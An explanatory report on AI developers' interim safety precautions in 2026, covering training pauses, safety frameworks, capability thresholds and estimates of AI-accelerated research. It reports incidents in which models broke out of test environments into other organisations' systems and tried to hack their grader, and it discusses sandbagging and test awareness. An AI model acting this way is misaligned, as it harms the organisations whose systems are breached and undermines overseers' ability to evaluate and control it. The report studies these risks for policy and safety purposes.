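# Interim safety precautions on the path to superintelligence: what AI developers commit to

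## The terms, the companies and the kinds of promise

Interim safety precautions are the measures that AI developers take, or promise to take, before anyone builds superintelligence, which is AI that outperforms the best people at virtually all intellectual tasks. A developer may test a new model for dangerous abilities, delay its training, hold back its release, wait before using it in research, or allow outside checks. Most of these measures are voluntary. They concern frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability yet reached, and the few companies that build them, called frontier developers.

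In the second half of 2026, the subject moved from policy documents into the news. OpenAI paused some of its training in August, six companies signed a safety accord with President Trump in September, and Anthropic disclosed in November that it had delayed training its next model. These announcements bind the companies to very different degrees.

### Superintelligence, as one word and as two

Developers do not share an exact definition of superintelligence. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, says the term typically means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Guy Zidkia, who runs the company mylo AI, defined it more sharply as intelligence that "surpasses the best human minds across virtually every field". By that definition, a system that programs as well as an average programmer does not qualify, and neither does one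 that beats every mathematician but is mediocre at everything else. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes AI as already "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain". If that continues, there may be no obvious day when AI first meets the definition, so a precaution needs a trigger that is narrower and easier to test.

The US government now uses nearly the same word for AI in general. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order's definition, which Giella quotes, refers to the existing legal definition of AI, which is roughly a machine-based system, such as a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards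 objectives that people have set. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, expects Congress to reserve "SI" for frontier models that are close to superintelligence or have reached it.

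The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the six companies signed on the same day as the order, covers frontier models in general. The industry still uses "superintelligence", spelled as one word, in its older sense.

### The companies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are the front-runners in late 2026. Anthropic made its stock market debut in November. OpenAI is still private, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that it would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, competes closely with both through its Gemini models. Meta is building towards superintelligence, while its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warns that it is hard to imagine people keeping control of a system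 a thousand times more capable than they are. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, makes Grok and is trying to catch up. The leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, did not sign the accord. Their models trail the best American ones by some months, and anyone can download many of them.

The gaps between the American companies are small. Amodei says they are rarely more than a few months, and so calls a six-week delay "very substantial". Amodei has an interest in calling it that, since the delay was Anthropic's own, but the description is fair because six weeks is half of a three-month lead.

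### What the precautions guard against

Misuse is the most familiar danger. A criminal might use a model to break into a hospital's computers, or someone with little training might get its help making a biological weapon. Amodei argues that how easily a model can be misused depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them.

Loss of control means that the model itself does something nobody asked for, so it can happen without a malicious user. The case that changed the debate came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an internal test of hacking ability. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes a swarm of AI agents attacking targets unrelated to their task and trying to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was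 minimal. But the essay warns that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm behaving the same way might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That is one executive's forecast, but the behaviour itself is documented, and not only at OpenAI. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems from test environments, and Meta also disclosed a testing incident, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

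Incidents like these are failures of alignment, the degree to which a model's aims and behaviour match what its developers intend. It takes time to improve alignment, find out what a new model can do and build safeguards to fit. If capabilities grow faster than this work, safeguards arrive late, and misuse and loss of control become more likely. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. The essay proposes pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei also counts serious economic disruption among the risks of AI, but testing, delays and audits do little to address that.

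### Where in a model's life a precaution can apply

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model processes an enormous amount of text and other data, and training adjusts its weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until it predicts such data well. The precaution at this stage is to start later. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to gain time to secure model weights and improve alignment, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei said that neither a security incident nor a credible fear of one prompted the delay.

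The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the developer sets the model tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and rewards it for completing them. Much of a model's skill at acting on its own comes from this stage, as do some of its bad habits, since a model can also earn reward by cheating. A developer can interrupt a run at this stage or refuse to start one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the company's slowdown in August 2026: the Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*, the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest deployment models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, while smaller training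 exercises and evaluations continued. The pause was therefore partial, as the title of ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) indicates.

Internal deployment means that the company uses the model for its own work, such as writing code and running experiments, often before any customer sees it. Outsiders may not know that the model exists. It runs close to the developer's most sensitive systems, and it can start helping to build its successor. A waiting period applies at this point. This is a fixed time after training during which the company may not use the model to make later models more capable.

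General release is the stage with the most familiar precautions, such as adding safeguards before launch or giving testers early access. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that encourages developers to give the US government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to an advanced model before release; earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). After release, a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

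Precautions that apply early in a model's development cover more risks than those that apply late. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse by customers, but not from a thief who copies the weights or a model that breaks out of a test. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal evaluation, so a rule that covered only releases would not have applied to it.

The stages are also hard to separate. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), advances in reasoning let the company improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A promise tied to new training runs can therefore fail to cover a real increase in ability.

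### Five kinds of statement

A completed act is something the company has already done, such as Anthropic's six-week delay. It is better evidence of intent than a promise because the company gave something up to do it, but it doesn't commit the company to anything for the next model. Amodei's added assurance that Anthropic would postpone the delayed model further if needed also covers only that model.

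An experiment is a practice that the company tries while remaining free to drop it. In November Amodei announced that, "as an experiment", Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it for research on making future models more capable. Because he called this an experiment, Anthropic could end the practice without breaking its word. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the passage and criticizes the measure as far too little.

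A company policy reaches further because it stays in force from one model to the next. It is usually a safety framework, a published document in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model with "High" capability must have sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a model with "Critical" capability must also have them during development. OpenAI can revise the framework on its own, and it calls the framework "a living document" that it expects to keep updating.

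A signed joint pledge is a single text that several companies sign. For example, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord, a successor to the voluntary pledges that AI companies made at the White House in 2023. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

A legal duty binds a company whether or not it has promised anything. Tort liability is the plainest example. Under this long-standing rule, those who fail to take reasonable care can owe damages to the people they harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that new AI laws should add to this liability and never weaken it, and agrees, but doubts that liability is enough by itself. Liability is weak as a precaution because courts normally award damages after the harm. A statute can impose duties before any harm occurs. For example,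 California's SB 53, a 2025 state law, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework.

A proposal for all developers is not one of these kinds of promise, though it often appears beside them in the same document. In the November essay, Amodei suggests that the law should impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, whereas Anthropic's own wait is 14 days. The September essay has a three-step plan, but Anthropic committed to only one step, admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's staff, systems and data. The remaining steps, coordination among companies in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments, depend on others. By November, about two months later, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

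### Six questions to ask of a promise

Readers can tell how firmly a statement holds from what kind of statement it is, but they need to read it more closely to understand its content. Six questions help them work out most of it.

1. What triggers it? Anthropic's 14-day wait starts only after the company trains a model that advances the frontier. A model that merely equals the best existing one would not set it off.

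2. What does it require? Fourteen days is a number that anyone can count. OpenAI's framework asks for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and two careful people could disagree about whether a given safeguard does.

3. What does it exempt? The 14-day wait covers research aimed at improving capabilities and leaves other uses of the model open. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it says that it would first confirm the change in the risk landscape, announce the adjustment and assess that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

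4. Who decides? At OpenAI a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership takes the final decision. Everyone in that chain works for the company that wants to deploy the model.

5. Who checks? News reports of OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's delay both relied on what the companies themselves said. An external auditor, an outside body that a developer hires to check that its controls work as stated, can test such claims. So can embedded evaluators such as METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models; Amodei calls their access the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing.

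6. What follows a breach? Trump called the White House Accord "morally binding", which leaves a signatory that ignores it facing embarrassment and perhaps an angry president. A developer that causes harm through lack of reasonable care can face a damages claim.

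## How company leaders describe the route to superintelligence

Most leaders of frontier developers expect superintelligence to come from a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research and the research produces more capable AI, which speeds up the research again. They differ on how soon this will lead to superintelligence and on how much of the research people should hand over to AI. These differences affect the precautions, since a company that expects superintelligence in ten years can put off problems that a company expecting it in two years cannot.

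### How the loop works

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides the work of building a frontier model into six phases, using a list from the research group Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing the research, building code and datasets, running the training, analysing the results and communicating them. Coding agents, models that write and run programs with little supervision, have taken over much of the building phase. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies.

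In this assisted research, people at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Recursive self-improvement becomes "full" only when models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. Altman drew the same distinction in a June 2025 essay, calling researchers' use of AI tools "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

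Automating coding speeds up research only to the extent that coding takes up research time. Suppose a research project takes ten days, five of them spent coding. If agents cut the coding time to zero, the project still takes five days, so research goes only twice as fast. To make it ten times as fast, agents would also have to take over nearly all the other work, including choosing what to try. Computing power also limits the gain, because a researcher with ten ideas and enough chips to test one of them benefits little from an agent that quickly codes all ten.

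### Amodei: a year or two, with a speed limit

Amodei usually writes of "powerful AI" or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" instead of superintelligence. The June essay bases its forecast on scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's general ability grows with the computing power used to build it. If the pattern holds for "only a year or two longer", Amodei thinks powerful AI will likely arrive between mid-2027 and mid-2028. In January, Amodei (2026) had written in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the feedback loop was perhaps one to two years from the point where one generation of AI builds the next by itself.

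Anthropic had earlier predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, put the chance of that at about 6% and criticized the prediction as too vague to check. The June wording gives a slightly later date and is no more precise.

Amodei argues that stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because it is possible to build AI safely; if Anthropic came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". But he thinks developers should slow down now. In September he wrote that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the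 world, and compares studying their alignment then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from.

Amodei wrote in September that companies must pursue self-improvement "very carefully, if at all", and in November he proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei barely argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The objection is fair, because the case for slowing down instead of stopping depends on a year or two of extra work being enough.

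### OpenAI: an intern, then a researcher

OpenAI has the most specific timetable. In autumn 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted AI that could do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out clearly specified pieces of research while people direct it, even when the same work would keep a skilled researcher busy for several days. The system planned for March 2028, an "automated AI researcher", would also work under human supervision, so OpenAI's published goal stops short of full recursive self-improvement.

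OpenAI says it does not yet know a safe way to go beyond that goal to full recursive self-improvement with systems that are still aligned. It also says that more capable systems can become harder to monitor, and it cannot assume that safety work will keep pace. It is going ahead partly because an automated researcher could also work on alignment and on defences against dangerous AI. As a safeguard, it promises to slow or stop development of any system that it cannot sufficiently protect, though OpenAI itself judges whether the protection is sufficient.

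*OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls AI an "alien mind" and hopes for a slowdown. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September plan. It also points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race it wants to slow.

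### The other leaders

Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is more cautious about dates. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he gave about even odds of human-level general AI by the end of the decade, and doubted that anyone yet knew whether AI could keep improving itself without human involvement. He thinks agents do well at coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. In the natural sciences, someone has to run the experiment, and choosing a good question is even harder.

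Musk told the same forum that AI might be smarter than any single human by the end of 2026 or during 2027, and smarter than all of humanity together by about 2030 or 2031. His main safety idea is that a model that cares above all about the truth should be less dangerous than one trained to say things it has reason to believe are false. This idea is a hope about alignment, and it includes no plan for what xAI would do if the hope failed.

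In a public letter of July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that Meta's systems had begun to improve themselves, slowly but undeniably, and that superintelligence was in sight. He promised a "personal superintelligence" for everyone and said Meta would be careful about which models it released openly.

Two others had departed from the common account by late 2025. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, argued for a "humanist superintelligence", strong in particular fields such as medicine and deliberately limited in its autonomy. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, expected progress from ever larger training runs to stall. He thought a system able to learn as well as a person was five to twenty years away and needed new ideas. If he is right that progress from larger training runs will stall, extrapolating scaling laws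 for another year or two, as Amodei does, will be misleading.

### What OpenAI's agents can do

OpenAI measures how much its researchers use agents and how often the agents succeed. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. The median researcher was then using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, reports that this figure had risen to $2,400. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that top researchers use $23,000 a day.

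Success rates are more informative than hours of agent work or spending, which measure only inputs. An agent that spends eight hours making no progress still counts as a full day of agent work, and higher spending may buy better research or only more of it. According to OpenAI's November figures, agents given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours completed an estimated 46% of them without help in October, up from 23% in March.

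Success rates varied widely around the average. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. A company with such agents can leave one to watch a run overnight, but still needs engineers for much of the software.

There are several reasons to be careful with the 46%. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so the sample leaves out work that nobody would trust to an agent, and it changes as trust grows. The real improvement is larger than measured if researchers now delegate harder tasks than they did in March, and smaller if they have learned to pick tasks that suit the agents. In the analysis OpenAI published in September, an AI classifier judged the outcomes, and the company excluded cases with uncertain outcomes. OpenAI calls its measurements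 preliminary.

The figure seems to conflict with the announcement that the research intern had arrived. By OpenAI's definition, an intern can do some tasks that take a skilled researcher days, yet a month later its agents were failing to finish more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks on their own. Both statements can be true because the definition allows human direction and sets no success rate. OpenAI's September data showed that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. The milestone is real but less demanding than it sounds, and OpenAI could declare the March 2028 goal met on similarly loose terms.

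### What Anthropic's code figures imply

Anthropic has published a different measure, the amount of each contributor's code that is accepted into the company's shared code ("merged") per day. In the second quarter of 2026, this was eight times the 2021–2024 level, up from 2.5 times in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026.

Eight times the code does not mean eight times the research. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what it does mean. The simplest version treats research as the product of two ingredients, code and everything else, each weighted by the share of time that it used to take:

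research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, β is 0.5. If the amount of code then rises eightfold and other work doesn't change, output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. The result changes little if code is easier or harder to substitute for other work than this formula assumes. If substitution is hard, an eightfold increase in code implies that coding has become enormously faster, which frees time for other work, whereas if it is easy, the increase implies a smaller speed-up, with researchers spending most of the day coding. Kwa gets between 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range of assumptions.

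The weak point in this estimate is the eightfold increase in code, because AI tends to write more lines than a person would for the same function. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers who could use AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines, though the uncertainty was wide. Dividing eight by 1.8 gives about 4.4 times as much code, and a researcher speed-up of around two times. People also ask agents for things they would never have bothered to write themselves, such as a diagram of all the tasks in a project, and these add many lines but little research. Kwa settles on about 2.5 times, but notes that colleagues at METR disagree.

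That is the speed-up for a single researcher. The company as a whole gains less because experiments also need computing power. Using an outside estimate of how much labour and computing power each contribute, Kwa converts a researcher speed-up of 2.8 times into research progress about 1.8 times as fast. This fits Anthropic's statement in April that the effect was "well short of" a sustained doubling and that the gains were more in engineering than in research judgment. *My picture of the present in AI* gave a lower outside estimate before that statement, of about 1.6 times for engineering work at OpenAI and Anthropic.

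Staff give higher numbers when asked directly. In March, the median estimate among Anthropic's employees was a fourfold increase in their own output. Such self-estimates are weak evidence. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR's May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report found that the report's staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

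### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

The best evidence so far comes from outsiders with access to internal data. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

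METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. The earlier rate covers March 2024 to October 2025, although Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes the comparison as being with a year ago. The figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, that score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

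The result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on choices in the analysis. When METR included models from all developers, the result fell to 1.4. One explanation is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

A faster pace could have causes other than AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR is confident that growth in training compute does not explain it. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. In late 2025 other factors probably mattered more. Readers cannot check the 80% judgment because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report and "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent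 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said that the removed material could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word for the most important part of the finding.

The index also leaves out a lot. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, which much research lacks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes from METR's tests of publicly available models that measuring is also getting harder.

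Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, draws much larger consequences from the doubling. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence. The argument goes like this:

1. Capabilities grow through better algorithms and through more training compute. AI has sped up only the algorithms, so for total progress to double, algorithmic progress must have become perhaps two to three times as fast.

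2. Better algorithms need both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times.

3. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough answer is ten times.

Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times with the company's internal models, which is consistent with this, although self-reports have the weakness already described. Cotra's estimate of ten is four times Kwa's 2.5, partly because Kwa was writing about an earlier period and counted only help with code. Kwa also works forward from code, while Cotra works back from the doubling through three assumptions, each of which raises the estimate. If the true acceleration is closer to 1.4 than 2, the required speed-up is much smaller.

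Cotra adds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration keeps compounding. This is the most aggressive reading of the evidence, and it depends on the feedback loop continuing to strengthen as the easy gains run out.

### Doubts about the route

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to start a company at the end of 2025, has argued for years that language models lack a working model of the physical world and cannot plan well, and that making them larger will not produce human-level intelligence. If he is right, a faster development loop would mostly produce better language models without reaching that level.

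Amodei replies by pointing to the track record. The January essay describes a public mood that swings every few months between claims that AI is "hitting a wall" and excitement over the latest breakthrough, while the underlying abilities rise smoothly. A second reply is that, even if LeCun is right about language models, agents good enough at research could help find whatever replaces them. But that works only if agents are improving at tasks like finding a new approach, and the evidence on this is thin. Their measured gains are greatest on well-defined tasks, and finding a new approach to intelligence is very poorly defined.

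Bottlenecks are another reason for doubt, which OpenAI raises about its own data. As agents take over the easy work, the tasks that are hardest to automate fill more of the researchers' time and determine how fast research moves, and computing power may come to matter more. METR looked for such bottlenecks at Anthropic and found no obvious one that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Kwa also points out that computing power is tripling every year, so research can speed up a good deal even where labour contributes little.

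I find the bottleneck argument the stronger of the two as a case against full recursive self-improvement arriving soon.

It is much weaker as an argument for slow progress. Anthropic's pace appears to have roughly doubled while people still chose the questions and did the planning, so a precaution that applied only once models worked entirely alone would not have applied during that change.

### Which precautions each account calls for

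Amodei sees the danger inside the company, in the months when a new model starts helping to build the next one. His account calls for limits on that use, of which Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small example, and for evaluators on the premises, since outsiders cannot see internal use. The June essay adds mandatory testing modeled on aviation, under which a government could block a release for any of four risks, including automated research.

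OpenAI's account depends on people effectively supervising an automated researcher, which requires monitoring agents throughout training and being willing to stop when monitoring fails. OpenAI also wants the law to require AI companies, including itself, to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Because OpenAI defined the intern loosely, such a law would need to specify in advance how progress is measured.

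If Hassabis is right that the loop may not close without people, there may be time to agree on common standards before it does, and the point at which it closes is the one to watch for. Musk's dates leave almost no time, so any safeguard that xAI means to rely on would have to exist already. Zuckerberg's promise to be careful about open releases covers a decision that Meta cannot reverse, but it does not cover a model that Meta uses only internally. Suleyman's approach would restrict what a company builds, which is a harder promise to keep than a delay because it has no end date.

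## Capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards

Safety frameworks usually tie precautions to a capability threshold, which is a specified level of dangerous ability. The company commits to having certain safeguards in place before going further if a model reaches that level. This design is attractive partly because people who disagree about the future can accept the same rule. Hassabis and Musk expect human-level AI at quite different dates, but a threshold applies whenever a model reaches it.

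The rule works only if the company notices when the condition is met and the required response is clear enough to follow, both of which are harder to achieve than they may seem.

### The steps from a danger to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a useful example because it spells out each step. The company first chooses which dangers to track. A danger qualifies if AI could plausibly cause the harm, tests can measure the relevant ability, and the harm would be severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. "New" means that nobody could have done the same thing with the tools of 2021. The three dangers that qualify are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. The company's Safety Advisory Group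 approves the account of how each could lead to severe harm.

The choice of which dangers to cover matters because a danger without a threshold does not trigger stronger safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, saying that it did not fit the definition of severe harm and that other company policies could handle it. But five months later, Google DeepMind's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a new threshold for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

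OpenAI defines two thresholds for each danger. A model at the "High" level significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while one at the "Critical" level opens a route with no precedent. In biology, a High model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known weapon. A Critical model lets an expert develop a dangerous new one, or can engineer a biological threat from start to finish by itself once someone connects it to laboratory equipment. The help to a novice is again measured against the tools of 2021, so the bar doesn't rise as AI in general improves. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from 2025, points out that the High definition could refer to a model that enables one novice in ten thousand or to one that enables them all.

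OpenAI runs automated tests on every model that the framework covers, and sets in advance a score for each test that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. Slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model, check the automated results. Since a criminal would try to get round a model's refusals, the testers use a version that almost never refuses, on its highest settings and with the best available supporting software. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or needs more study. It may weigh other evidence against the scores.

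OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. That is accurate, but the company needs an upper bound to know that the model cannot do something dangerous. The 2025 critique recommends a safety buffer. For example, if a score of 80% on a test would indicate danger, and better prompting usually adds ten points within a few months of release, the company should act at 70%.

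Such a buffer works only if the model performs as well as it can in tests. OpenAI lists "sandbagging", or underperforming in tests, among the problems it is still studying, and suggests either finding a way around it or assuming a conservative upper bound. The problem is no longer remote, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being tested than its predecessor did. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this finding from OpenAI's own summary. A model that recognizes a test does not necessarily hold back, but its score is harder to trust.

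If the model has crossed a threshold, the company has to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI considers malicious users and misaligned models separately. On the risk from malicious users, it can argue that the model refuses dangerous requests and resists tricks, that monitoring would catch an abuser in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. On the risk of misalignment, it can argue that the model cannot act alone, that it reliably follows human values or instructions, that human and automated overseers would stop it, or that it lacks the access it would need to cause harm.

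The argument from good behaviour is the weakest of these. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that a model that took harmful actions only rarely could pass every behavioural test and still do damage after release. The critique also objects that the "sufficiently minimize" standard could apply equally well to any danger. OpenAI commits to setting a level of effectiveness for each safeguard, but it chooses that level separately for each deployment.

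In the final step, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or call for stronger safeguards. Leadership then makes the decision, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees it. According to the critique, leadership will get its way whatever the group and the committee think. That is a prediction about how people will behave, though the formal powers support it, since the group only advises.

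Even giving advice requires staff to do the tests. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI replied that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Five frameworks compared

Companies have borrowed from one another's frameworks. OpenAI cites Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a parallel to its own reports on capabilities and safeguards, and says Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* influenced its criteria for choosing which dangers to cover. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that recur across the industry, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests and a procedure for updates, but stresses that each policy takes its own approach.

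The table below gives the main provisions and the date of each text. The rows for Meta and xAI are based on their 2025 versions, so they are a guide to the design but may not match the wording in force in December 2026.

| Company and text | Dangers covered | Trigger | Required response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | High: significantly increases an existing route to severe harm. Critical: opens a new one | High: security controls, plus safeguards before deployment. Critical: safeguards during development too, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them | Safety Advisory Group recommends, leadership decides, a board committee oversees |
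| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3 (February 2026) | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; automated AI research; sabotage by a misaligned model | Significant help with making such weapons; a large acceleration of AI progress; opportunities for high-stakes sabotage | Protections against misuse and theft; published risk reports; no unilateral commitment to pause | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
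| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; accelerated AI research; misalignment | A "Critical Capability Level"; lower "Tracked" levels give earlier warning of less extreme risks | A safety case review before external launch and, for advanced AI research abilities, before large-scale internal use | Internal governance bodies |
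| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks | Critical: would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario. High: gives significant help towards one | Critical: stop development. High: no release until the risk falls | Senior leaders |
| xAI, *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control | Answers 1 in 20 or more restricted requests, or lies in half or more of the cases in an honesty test | Bring the rates below these limits before deployment | Staff whom xAI names as owners of each risk |

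One important difference is when the safeguards apply. At OpenAI and Meta, the most serious level affects development itself. Google DeepMind relies mainly on safety case reviews, which are detailed analyses meant to show that the company has reduced the risk to a manageable level. For most dangers, the review comes before an external launch. Flynn and colleagues extended it to large-scale internal use only for models that could greatly accelerate AI research. A model with dangerous hacking abilities can also do harm before launch, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

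xAI's triggers are the only ones in the table with numbers, which makes them the easiest to check. Unfortunately they measure how the model behaves with its safeguards on, and not what it is able to do. A model that knew how to make a weapon and refused 96 requests in 100 would meet the limit, and a determined user would look for the other four. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, relied on a similar measurement. The 2025 critique called that approach totally inadequate, because safeguards usually work against someone who merely asks and often fail against someone who tries to defeat them. OpenAI has since moved to measuring the underlying ability, at the price of vaguer thresholds.

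At all five companies, people inside the company decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Some of the frameworks provide for outside opinions, but under OpenAI's, for example, third parties evaluate a model when the company considers this warranted and such an evaluation is "available and feasible".

### OpenAI's promised rewrite

On 18 August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, but it gave no date. Constantin (2026) covered the announcement in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, a title that reasonably describes what OpenAI said it needed.

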